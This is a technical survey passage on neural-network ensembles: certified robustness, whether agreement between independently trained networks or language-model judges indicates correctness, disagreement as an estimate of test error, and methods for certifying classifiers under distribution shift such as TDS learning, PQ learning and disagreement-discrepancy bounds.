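In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) applied this to ensembles of five networks trained with different amounts of noise. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, using the version that gives more weight to members with higher certified accuracy. SWEEN is an older ensemble method that also uses smoothing.

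| Certified radius R | Single network | SWEEN | CEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 43% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 26% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 11% | 16% | 20% |
| 2.0 | 1% | 4% | 8% |

Sadig and colleagues also attacked one member at a time and measured how well the attacks worked across the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 0.03, the success rate was 46% for CEAR and 60.1% for SWEEN. The rate was 48.3% for a version of CEAR without the varied noise and with a different voting rule, so varying the noise may explain only a small part of the improvement.

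Developers cannot simply combine certificates from separate networks. Some ensembles try their members in a fixed order and return the first certified answer. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) proves that the resulting certificate can be false. Suppose the first network cannot certify its answer for an image, so the ensemble returns the second network's certified answer, "cat". The first network may still be able to certify "dog" for a slightly different image within the distance the "cat" certificate covers. The ensemble would then return "dog" for that image, although the certificate guarantees "cat".

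### How this fits with selection by agreement

Selection by agreement keeps networks whose outputs are similar, whereas uniqueness scores favour networks that fail differently. This looks like a contradiction, but the methods measure different things:

| Two networks on the same input | Increases their disagreement? | Counts as a mutual error? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | No | No |
| One right, one wrong | Yes | No |
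| Both wrong, same answer | No | Yes |
| Both wrong, different answers | Yes | Yes |

Both methods favour networks that are right everywhere. They conflict when one network errs alone, or when two make the same mistake. For example, suppose the correct answer is "yes" for every x between −1 and 1, and a network answers "yes" when its output is positive. Three networks compute these functions:

- N₁(x) = 1 − 1.5·ReLU(x)
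- N₂(x) = 1 − 2·ReLU(x)
- N₃(x) = 1 − 1.5·ReLU(−x)

All three are right at x = 0, which serves as the agreement point. N₁ and N₂ are both wrong near x = 1, and N₃ is wrong near x = −1. N₁ and N₂ differ by at most 0.5, while N₁ and N₃ differ by as much as 1.5. Selecting by agreement therefore picks N₁ and N₂, even though they share an error and N₁ and N₃ do not.

| Network | Disagreement score | Uniqueness score |
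|---|---|---|
| N₁ | 1 | 50% |
| N₂ | 1.25 | 50% |
| N₃ | 1.75 | 100% |

Selection by agreement would remove N₃ first, although the ensemble method would replace it last. On its own, N₃ is no better than N₁, since each is wrong on a sixth of the region. But the average of N₁ and N₃ is never below 0.25, so together they are right everywhere, while the average of N₁ and N₂ is wrong near x = 1.

The best method for a task depends on whether labels are available. A mutual error is defined relative to a known label, so it is undefined in a new region where nobody knows the correct answers. Selection by agreement can work there, but it relies on the Karenina hypothesis.

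A verifier can partly test that hypothesis near labelled inputs. In the first MNIST ensemble at ε = 0.02, it found mutual errors in 198 of 2,000 cases, even though every unperturbed image was a 0 that all ten networks had recognised. Selection by agreement depends on how often the two wrong answers were the same, which these counts do not show.

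## Whether agreement between networks is evidence of correctness

Suppose two classifiers each sort images into ten classes and label 80% of them correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, both are right on 64% of images and both give the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 / 9, or 0.44%, so they are right 99.3% of the time when they agree. If they make exactly the same errors instead, they always agree and are right 80% of the time, so the second classifier adds no information.

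Real pairs fall between these extremes. Let r be the share of inputs on which both classifiers are right, w the share on which both are wrong, and s the fraction of those joint errors on which they give the same wrong answer. Then

Pr[right | they agree] = r / (r + w·s)

For two classifiers with 80% accuracy, this gives:

| Both wrong (w) | Same wrong answer (s) | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
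| 4%, as under independence | One time in nine | 99.3% |
| 4% | Always | 94.1% |
| 10% | One time in nine | 98.4% |
| 10% | Always | 87.5% |
| 20%, every error shared | One time in nine | 97.3% |
| 20% | Always | 80.0% |

Agreement is weaker evidence when accuracy is low, as it may be on unfamiliar inputs. Even if their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, two classifiers with 30% accuracy on ten classes are right only 62% of the time when they agree. With two classes and 40% accuracy, they are right 31% of the time when they agree, which is less often than either is right overall.

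The Karenina hypothesis holds only if correct outputs are alike, wrong outputs differ, and separate training runs are independent enough that networks seldom err on the same inputs. Correct outputs are alike by definition when each input has one right answer, but they may differ when an input has several, as when a car can pass an obstacle on either side. Experiments must determine whether the other two conditions hold.

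### Disagreement and test error

If two networks are each wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, the fraction on which they disagree can range from 0, when their errors are identical, to 2ε, when they are never wrong on the same input. Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that networks trained on separate datasets disagree on a fraction close to ε. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same for networks trained on one dataset with different random seeds.

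The table shows their results for CIFAR-10. Each figure is an average over 100 networks trained on 10,000 images.

| What differs between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting parameters | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting parameters | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Developers could train a second copy of a network and estimate the error of both from how often they disagree on unlabelled images. The disagreement rate tracked small changes in test error when Jiang and colleagues varied the networks' width, depth and other settings.

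This supports using agreement as a measure of accuracy, but also shows that the networks do not err independently. In the notation above, the disagreement rate is 2ε − w(1 + s). For the networks that differ only in their starting parameters, w(1 + s) is 36.7%. Since s is at most 1, both networks must be wrong together on at least 18.4% of images. If their errors were independent, that figure would be 11.4%, and if the errors were also evenly spread, the networks would disagree on about 55% of images instead of 31%.

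If the two classifiers with 80% accuracy disagree on 20% of inputs, they are right between 87.5% and 100% of the time when they agree. The exact figure depends on how often they give the same wrong answer, which the disagreement rate does not measure.

Shared training data accounts for some of the agreement. Networks with different starting parameters disagreed 4.1 percentage points less often when they had trained on the same images, but their test error was practically unchanged.

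Even separate data does not make errors independent, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of training runs that produce a network that errs on x. Two independent runs both err on a random input with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The probability that two networks both err on an input equals the value predicted by independence, (E[θ])², only if every input is equally hard, where θ is the fraction of networks that err on a given input. If no network errs on half the inputs and 40% of networks err on each of the others, the average error is 20%. Two networks then err together on 8% of inputs, twice the 4% that independence predicts.

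### The explanation from calibration

Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement equals test error, on average over training runs, if the ensemble of all possible runs is calibrated. The ensemble is calibrated if the share of networks choosing a class matches how often that class is correct. For example, among the images that 70% of networks call a cat, 70% must be cats.

The proof is short for two classes. On inputs where a share q of networks answer "cat" and the rest answer "dog", two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). By calibration, a share q of these inputs are cats, on which 1 − q of the networks are wrong, and a share 1 − q are dogs, on which q of the networks are wrong. The average error is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which also equals 2q(1 − q). With q = 0.7, both rates are 42%. They match because, under calibration, the true label is distributed like the answer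 of one more network from the same training procedure.

When every network gives the same answer for an input, q is 1, and calibration requires that answer to be right. The theorem therefore assumes the Karenina hypothesis for unanimous answers and cannot be used to support it.

If calibration is only approximate, disagreement and error differ by at most the class-aggregated calibration error. For the networks that differ only in their starting parameters, this limit is 9.8 percentage points and the actual difference is 3.0.

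The equality also holds only on average over inputs. Nakkiran and Bansal found that many inputs have more disagreement than error, many have more error than disagreement, and the two kinds roughly cancel out. This rules out a simpler explanation, in which every network is right on easy inputs and guesses at random on hard ones, because error and disagreement would then match on each input. Relying on agreement is dangerous on inputs with more error than disagreement, since networks tend to give the same wrong answer there.

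### Kirsch and Gal's objection

In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) object that the argument is circular. To know that disagreement equals error on a new dataset, one has to know that the ensemble is calibrated there. Checking calibration requires labels, and anyone who has the labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after seeing a preprint of the criticism.

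Kirsch and Gal also simplify the theory. The expected disagreement rate is the error rate the ensemble would have if its vote shares were the true probabilities of each class. Its accuracy as a prediction of the ensemble's actual error rate therefore depends on the accuracy of those vote shares.

An ensemble that is calibrated on familiar data may not stay calibrated on other data. Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the CIFAR-10 test set and CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. On both datasets, calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was markedly worse on CINIC-10.

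The theory is therefore least reliable where disagreement is high, which is where a developer most needs a warning. But the criticism applies mainly to the theory's explanation, because test error in the same experiments still rose almost linearly with disagreement. The calibration measures do not explain why.

### Disagreement on a new distribution

Jiang and colleagues also tested networks on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained each network on one style and tested it on all four. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to test error except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. A developer with only unlabelled images could not have known in advance that disagreement would be a poor estimate of test error in these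 cases.

Baek and colleagues studied a different regularity in 2022, called agreement-on-the-line. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a pattern in which, across many distribution shifts, two networks' agreement on the new distribution rises linearly with their agreement on the old one. Suppose one pair's agreement falls from 95% to 80% and another's from 85% to 60%. If accuracy follows the same line, a network with 90% accuracy on the old distribution will have 70% on the new one.

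Drawing the agreement line takes no labels from the new distribution, but confirming that accuracy follows the line requires them. If the networks share a shortcut, accuracy could fall without agreement falling. Suppose every network recognises boats by the water around them, which works for 95% of the training photographs. If the new photographs show boats on trailers, the networks will continue to agree, and the line will show no drop, while nearly all their answers are wrong.

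Kirsch and Gal describe a comparison by Garg and colleagues, also from 2022, in which a method based on the networks' confidence estimated accuracy better than disagreement did. Its estimates also got worse as the shift grew.

### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification and the system takes the majority answer. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions by running them on many inputs and assuming that both were right whenever they agreed. Their reasoning was that two programs seemed unlikely to contain identical faults, which is essentially the Karenina hypothesis applied to human programmers.

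*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the experiment that Butler and Finelli later cited against this assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs, nine at one and 18 at the other, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests, and they used a different 200 for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

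They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and checked the results against a separate, heavily tested program. Each program had to produce 241 true-or-false results per input, and a single mismatch counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, and the other 21 were right on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level, according to a passage of theirs that the engineer Jack Ganssle quotes on his blog.

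The students had also named similar parts of the problem as the hardest, which fits the idea that varying difficulty produces joint errors. But two programs that fail on the same input may give different wrong results, since they may differ from the reference in different places among the 241 results. The count of joint failures is therefore stronger evidence about w than about s.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test code. They combined five such systems, 23 language models and three programming languages, and accepted 48 programs. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. They traced many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

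Majority voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average group would have failed about 0.3 times.

The other 5,452 groups failed 416 times on average, and a vote can fail only on the 429 inputs where at least two programs fail. Most groups therefore removed the shared errors completely, but those that failed at all usually failed on nearly all 429 inputs. A developer who saw three of these programs agree would need to know which kind of group they belonged to, and could not tell from the agreement alone.

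### Shared errors in language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured s directly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They counted how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, using published answers to multiple-choice questions.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
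| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, matched more often than others. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these similarities.

Models probably choose the same wrong answers partly because one wrong option in a question is often more plausible than the rest. This doesn't make their agreement any more trustworthy, because if most models choose the same wrong option, another model will usually choose it too.

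The effect appears when one language model judges others. Kim and colleagues graded models by using another model's answers as the standard of correctness. This overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because their wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the judge's. It also underestimated stronger models, which lost credit for correct answers to questions the judge got wrong.

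Raw agreement rates can be misleading when accuracy varies, as two very accurate models will agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore use a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong answers. For the two classifiers with 80% accuracy, it is 64.4%. If they agree on 80% of inputs, κ is 0.44, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure uses the probabilities that each model gives to the possible answers. Goel and colleagues find that the errors of leading language models become more alike as the models become more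 capable.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied panels of language models that choose the better of two responses. With only two options, any two wrong judges give the same answer, so s is always 1. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five models with two styles of prompt. The average correlation ρ between the judges' errors was 0.206, where independent errors would give 0. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

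n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

This number measures how much the average of the votes varies by chance, not how accurate a majority vote will be. Treating the ten votes as independent still led to false certainty. On one kind of question, a test that did this found a significant difference between two systems in 79% of samples, while a test that counted each question once found one in 52%.

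Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each 91% to 93% accurate on one benchmark, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When two judges with 92% accuracy and this error correlation agree, they are right about 95% of the time, compared with 99% if their errors were independent. The three models' majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% if their errors were independent. On a second benchmark, where their average accuracy was 71%, the majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

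Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause. Adjusting for how difficult the questions were for weaker models barely changed the correlation on the first benchmark. The leading models shared far fewer errors with the weaker ones, so adding five weaker judges to a panel of six leading models raised its accuracy from 90% to 91.5%.

One of their smaller comparisons resembles selection by agreement, where the networks usually differ only in their random seed. Two judges that differed only in their fine-tuning seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

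These results, which concern language models, show that a different developer, design or prompt is not enough to make errors independent. They do not show how often small controllers share errors, because language models train on much of the same text as one another and are far larger than the controllers in Amir and colleagues' experiments.

### Agreement produced by the training procedure

Networks can also agree because training pushes them towards the same function, whether or not that function is accurate. Eaton and colleagues prove this for networks that predict a number. They measure disagreement, D, as the average squared difference between two networks' outputs, and error as the average squared difference from the true value. Let N̄ be the average of the two networks. Then

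D(N₁, N₂) = 2·error(N₁) + 2·error(N₂) − 4·error(N̄)

If one network's output is too high by 1 everywhere and the other's is too low by 1, their average is perfect and D, the mean squared difference between their outputs, is 4. If both are too high by 1, averaging them does not reduce the error and D is 0. Two networks can therefore differ greatly only if averaging them would remove a lot of error.

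A network with 2n neurons can contain two networks with n neurons each and output their average. Let R(n) be the lowest error that any network with n neurons can reach. If both networks reach it, the error of their average is at least R(2n), so

D(N₁, N₂) ≤ 4·(R(n) − R(2n))

Suppose the lowest error is 0.30 with n neurons and 0.29 with 2n. Then D is at most 0.04, so the two networks' outputs typically differ by at most 0.2, although each is typically wrong by about 0.55. The networks agree because doubling their size would barely reduce the error, which can be true whether the error is large or small.

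Eaton and colleagues illustrate this with stacking, a method that trains several models separately and combines their outputs by linear regression. Suppose one in a million of the available models predicts perfectly and the others are useless. If two teams each stack 100 randomly chosen models, almost certainly all of those models will be useless. The teams' combined predictions will then be close to each other but badly wrong.

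The theorem assumes that training gets close to the lowest possible error for the network's size, which ordinary training may not do. Some of the error may also be noise that no model could predict, in which case two networks can agree because both have found the best available answer. But the theorem does show that close agreement between independently trained networks can be explained without assuming that they are accurate.

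### Average and worst-case agreement

These measurements are all averages over sampled inputs, whereas selection by agreement uses the PDT, the largest difference between two networks anywhere in an input region. If the PDT is at most α, the average squared difference is at most α² for every distribution over the region. But a small average squared difference does not guarantee a small PDT. Two networks that differ by 100 on four inputs in a million and are identical on the rest have an average squared difference of 0.04 but a PDT of 100.

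The finding that disagreement rates match test error is therefore weak support for using PDTs. It gives no information about the rare inputs that can determine a PDT, and a pair with a very low disagreement rate could have one of the worst PDTs in the pool.

The evidence of shared errors carries over better, because an input on which two networks make the same mistake adds nothing to either measure. But chance could hardly produce a low PDT over a large region, although it might lead two networks to give the same wrong answer on a few test inputs. If their PDT is 2 and one of them errs by 50 at some point, the other must err in the same direction by at least 48 there, and their errors can differ by at most 2 at every other point in the region. So either the networks are close to correct or something is causing both to make the same mistake.

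Amir and colleagues provide the only direct evidence on which of these is more common. In all five of their comparisons, pairs of good networks had lower average PDTs than pairs of bad ones, which supports the Karenina hypothesis for those tasks. However, a few bad pairs could still agree closely despite the higher average, and the networks in those pairs could survive the selection together.

### When agreement should raise confidence

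How much agreement should change our minds depends on one comparison. Suppose network A has given an answer and network B gives the same one. The odds that A is right are then multiplied by

Pr[B agrees | A is right] / Pr[B agrees | A is wrong]

For the two independent classifiers with 80% accuracy, this ratio is 0.8 / 0.022, or 36, which raises the odds from 4:1 to 144:1. For two judges with 92% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.56, it is only about 1.6. If A and B always make the same mistakes, the ratio is 1, and adding more networks like them would not help.

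Agreement between networks A and B is strong evidence that A is correct when B would probably have given a different answer if A had been wrong. This is more plausible when there are many possible answers rather than two, and when the networks learned from separately collected and labelled data. It is also more plausible if the networks have already disagreed in similar situations, because this shows that their training allows them to give different answers.

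When networks share something that would lead them all to the same wrong answer, that shared cause is a better explanation of their agreement than correctness. If the people who labelled the training images called every tram a bus, networks trained on those labels will all classify trams as buses, whatever their seeds or designs. An ambiguous specification can also lead to shared errors, as Ron and colleagues found with programs in three languages.

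Shortcuts are harder to notice because they work on the training distribution. In the experiments by Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis described earlier, the random seed affected which grammatical rule a model learned only for an intermediate range of training sets. Outside that range, models trained with different seeds would tend to learn the same rule, even if it was wrong. Training more copies on the same data would not reveal the problem, but training some on more varied sentences might.

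If developers can label some inputs from the new setting, they can test more directly whether agreement indicates correctness by checking the networks' answers on a random sample of inputs where they all agree. If all 300 answers in a sample are correct, then by the 3/n rule developers can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of agreed answers from that distribution are wrong.

For networks with a low PDT, a single label can be enough to reject the whole pool. If no two networks differ by more than 2 anywhere in the region, and one is wrong by 50 on a labelled input, the others are wrong by at least 48 on that input. A correct answer there would be much weaker evidence that the networks generalise, since they could still share an error elsewhere in the region.

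## Certifying a network on a new input distribution

Developers can often collect inputs from a new setting long before anyone has labelled them. A hospital considering a network trained elsewhere already has its own scans, but specialists may need months to establish which patients had the disease. The unlabelled scans show how the inputs have changed, but a guarantee about the network's population error at the hospital also requires an assumption about the missing labels.

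### Two error rates for the same inputs

Suppose each input x is either 0 or 1, and a classifier predicts that the label y equals x. In the training data, half the labels are 1, and x is 1 in 90% of the cases labelled 1 and in 30% of those labelled 0. So x is 1 in 60% of cases overall, and the classifier's error rate is 20%. In the new data, x is 1 in 90% of cases and there are no labels.

One common assumption, covariate shift, is that the probability of each label given the input stays the same. In training, 25% of the inputs with x = 1 have the label 0, and 12.5% of those with x = 0 have the label 1. The new error is then

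0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 12.5% = 23.75%

Another common assumption, label shift, is that the mix of labels changes but the probability of each input given the label does not. This would fit a disease that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. Here, x can equal 1 in 90% of cases only if every label is now 1. The classifier is then wrong only when x = 0, which is 10% of the time.

The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them would not help. If neither assumption holds, the error could be anything from 0% to 100%.

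Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that knowing the training distribution and the new input distribution exactly is not enough to calculate an arbitrary classifier's error on the new inputs. The calculation also requires an assumption about the shift that determines how likely each label is for each new input. No method of estimating the error can therefore work for every kind of shift.

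If developers know that the shift is a covariate shift, they can reweight their labelled examples. In the example, inputs of 1 have become 1.5 times as common and inputs of 0 a quarter as common. Weighting the old errors accordingly gives an error rate of 23.75% again. This works only if the training distribution could have produced every new input, because developers have no labelled examples to reweight for OOD inputs.

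Methods that seem to need no assumption rely on an implicit one. Estimating error from how often two networks disagree, for instance, assumes calibration in the new setting. Garg and colleagues estimate error from the network's confidence. On labelled data from the old setting, they choose a threshold so that the share of inputs with confidence below it equals the error rate. Their estimate for the new setting is the share of new inputs below the same threshold. On image and language datasets, this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but they acknowledge that it must fail for some shifts. For example, it would underestimate the error of a network that is confidently wrong on the new inputs.

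### Learning with the option to refuse

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learning algorithm decline to answer. In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled inputs from the new one. It then either refuses or returns a classifier. In the simplest version, one unknown function f from a known class gives the correct label in both settings. The learner has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

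- Soundness: if it returns a classifier, the classifier's population error in the new setting is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the new inputs follow the training distribution, it does not refuse.

A learner could meet one condition alone by always refusing, and the other alone by always returning something. Together, the two conditions give a guarantee with no assumption about the new inputs. The guarantee still relies on an assumption about the labels, which is that f belongs to the class and stays the same.

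In practice, no function in the class may fit the labels perfectly. The guarantee then includes a joint-error term:

λ = the smallest value, over all functions f in the class, of (error of f in training + error of f in the new setting)

The new error is at most a constant multiple of λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid a term proportional to λ. Stavropoulos (2026) points out in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that estimating λ generally requires labels from the new setting. In the example with one binary input, λ is 43.75% under covariate shift and 30% under label shift. The certificate therefore guarantees only that if some function in the class does well in both settings, the returned classifier will do well in the new one.

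### Comparing moments

The learner checks only the moments of the two input distributions, because testing whether the distributions are the same would take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of input values, d. A moment is the average of a product of input values, such as x₁, x₁² or x₁x₂, and its degree is the number of values multiplied together.

With labels of −1 and +1, the basic algorithm has two steps:

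1. Estimate all moments of the new inputs up to a chosen degree, and refuse if any of them differs noticeably from its value in training.
2. Otherwise, fit a polynomial p of limited degree to the training labels and return the sign of p as the classifier.

The guarantee requires every function f in the class to lie between two low-degree polynomials, so that p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every x. The average squared gap between these polynomials must also be small on the training distribution. The squared gap is itself a polynomial, so its average is a weighted sum of moments. If the moments of the training and new distributions match up to a high enough degree, the average is nearly the same on both.

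Since p and p_down are both close to f in training, they are close to each other, and matching moments keep them close in the new setting. The gap between p_up and p_down also stays small there, and f always lies inside it. When the sign of p is wrong, p differs from f by at least 1. With all averages taken over the new inputs, this gives

new error ≤ average of (p − f)² ≤ 2 × average of (p − p_down)² + 2 × average of (p_up − p_down)²

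If each of the last two averages is 0.01, the new error is at most 4%. The argument works for any new distribution because the two polynomials bound f from above and below at every input, much as an UNSAT answer covers every point of a region.

The work required rises quickly with the number of input values. Aurora's 30 input values have 46,376 products of degree 4 or less, while the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image have about 3.7 trillion.

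This algorithm builds its own classifier, but developers usually want to certify a network they have already trained. Stavropoulos describes a 2024 test that works for any classifier h. The test also compares moments weighted by h's outputs, known as Chow parameters. If these match too, h's error on the new distribution is at most about its training error plus λ. The network can be arbitrarily complex, because the test only runs it on inputs. But λ still depends on a class simple enough to have the enclosing polynomials. If no function in that class comes close to the correct labels in both settings, λ is large and the certificate guarantees little.

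### Where the method is efficient

Klivans and colleagues give efficient algorithms for several standard classes, including halfspaces, which classify an input by which side of a flat boundary it lies on. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, by Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), adds efficient algorithms for neural networks that predict a number. The table leaves out constants and smaller factors, and its last two rows come from the 2025 paper.

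| Class | Distribution of training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces with a boundary through the origin | Log-concave (single-peaked, such as the normal distribution) | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| All halfspaces, if one fits every label | Normal | d^log(1/ε) |
| All halfspaces, with any labels | Normal, or random bits | d^(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees with s nodes | Random bits | d^log(s/ε) |
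| Networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid (S-shaped) units | Bounded | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| A single ReLU | Bounded | Polynomial in d, times 2^(1/ε) |

The 2025 results also cover deeper networks, but the running time quickly becomes impractical. For general networks with k neurons in the first hidden layer and t layers of weights, the upper limit on running time has 2 raised to a power of about k√k · 2^(t−1)/ε. A network shaped like Aurora has k = 32 and t = 3, so with ε = 0.1 the power is over 7,000. Faster algorithms may exist. The learner fits polynomials instead of training a network in the usual way, so the results show that the polynomials can do about as well as the best network of a given design.

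The results for networks need one assumption about the new setting, a limit on the size of its labels. Error is measured by squared differences, so a few enormous labels on rare inputs could dominate it without affecting the unlabelled data. The 2025 paper proves that some such limit is necessary.

Some classes take much longer to learn when the learner has the option to refuse. When the inputs are normally distributed in d dimensions, ordinary learning of convex sets takes time roughly exponential in √d, but Klivans and colleagues prove that TDS learning takes time exponential in d.

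Every row of the table also assumes something about the training inputs, which seems unavoidable. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that an efficient TDS learner for halfspaces with arbitrary training inputs would also solve a learning problem that has been open for decades and that most researchers believe is intractable. They avoid this obstacle by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the new data.

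Stavropoulos improves the guarantee itself. Earlier versions allowed a new error of λ plus the lowest training error in the class, plus ε. His learner has to return a classifier h that satisfies, for every f in the class,

(share of new inputs on which h and f disagree) ≤ (training error of f) + ε

Let f be the function that achieves λ. The new error of h is at most its disagreement with f plus the new error of f, and this sum is at most λ + ε. The condition involves no new labels, so a learner can work towards it directly. He also shows that the number of examples this takes depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class, which also appears in bounds without any shift. For halfspaces with normally distributed inputs, he proves that algorithms that rely on estimated averages, as moment tests do, take at least about d^(1/ε) time.

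### Refusing single inputs

Completeness guarantees acceptance only when the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, so a TDS learner may refuse after a harmless shift. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the new inputs evenly between 0 and 1. Every new input lies within the training range, but the average has risen from 0 to 0.5, so the moment test fails and the learner refuses.

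In PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, the learner returns a classifier and a selector that decides separately for each input whether to accept it or abstain. The selector may reject at most a share η of the training distribution, and a new input should seldom be both accepted and misclassified. In the example, a selector with a small η has to accept nearly all the new inputs.

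Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give a faster algorithm for this. It repeatedly looks for a region that contains a much larger share of the new inputs than of the training inputs, using polynomials weighted by the classifier's answers, and rejects every input there. Let f be the function that achieves λ. The probability that a new input is accepted and misclassified is at most

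(new error of f) + (training error of f + lowest training error in the class) / η + ε

If both training errors are 0.1% and η is 5%, the middle term is 4%. Allowing fewer rejections makes the guarantee weaker, and even slightly noisy labels can make it useless. The guarantee also sets no limit on how many new inputs the selector rejects. If they all look unlike the training data, the selector may reject every one. That would be sensible, but the developer would have no classifier for the new setting.

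Klivans, Patel and colleagues prove that PQ learning and TDS learning are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor, for arbitrary training distributions. A TDS learner refuses only when it detects a difference between the training and test inputs, and their algorithm uses many such refusals to locate the regions where the inputs differ.

### Searching for a harmful alternative

TDS learning has not produced certificates for the deep networks that people use on photographs. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, offer a bound for such networks that depends on an assumption they can justify only by experiment. For a network h and another classifier g, they define the disagreement discrepancy:

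Δ(h, g) = (share of new inputs on which h and g disagree) − (share of old inputs on which they disagree)

If g always gave the correct label, the new error of h would be exactly its old error plus Δ(h, g). Since nobody has that g, Rosenfeld and Garg search for a critic, a classifier that agrees with h on old inputs and disagrees with it as often as possible on new ones. They assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the correct labels. With n old inputs and m new ones, it then holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

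new error ≤ measured old error + measured Δ(h, critic) + √((n + 4m) · ln(1/δ) / (2nm))

Suppose h errs on 5% of old inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old inputs and 20% of new ones. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.01, the bound is 5% + (20% − 2%) + 3.4% = 26.4%. With only 68 new inputs, as in the paper's smallest test set, the last term rises to about 19%.

The reason for the assumption is that nobody chose the correct labels to make h look bad, whereas the search chooses the critic to do that. In the example with one binary input, the worst critic always answers 0. It disagrees with the classifier on 90% of new inputs and 60% of old ones, which gives a bound of 20% + 30% = 50% before any allowance for sampling. The bound covers both the 23.75% and the 10%. It would not cover a new setting in which every label was the opposite of x, because the error there is 100%.

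The critic must also be fairly simple, because an unrestricted critic could match h on every old input and differ from it on every new one. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear functions of either the network's internal features or its output scores. They tested the bound on 11 image datasets and compared it with methods that only estimate the error, including the confidence threshold of Garg and colleagues. In the table, "held" means the true error was no higher than the predicted error, and "distance" is the average difference between the two in percentage points. Domain-adversarial training, shown separately, discourages features that distinguish old inputs from new ones.

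| Method | Held | Distance | Held, domain-adversarial | Distance, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 30.0% | 6.7 | 18.3% | 8.4 |
| Critic on internal features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
| Critic on output scores | 98.9% | 15.0 | 75.0% | 9.4 |
| The same, without the sampling term | 75.6% | 8.3 | 41.7% | 6.4 |

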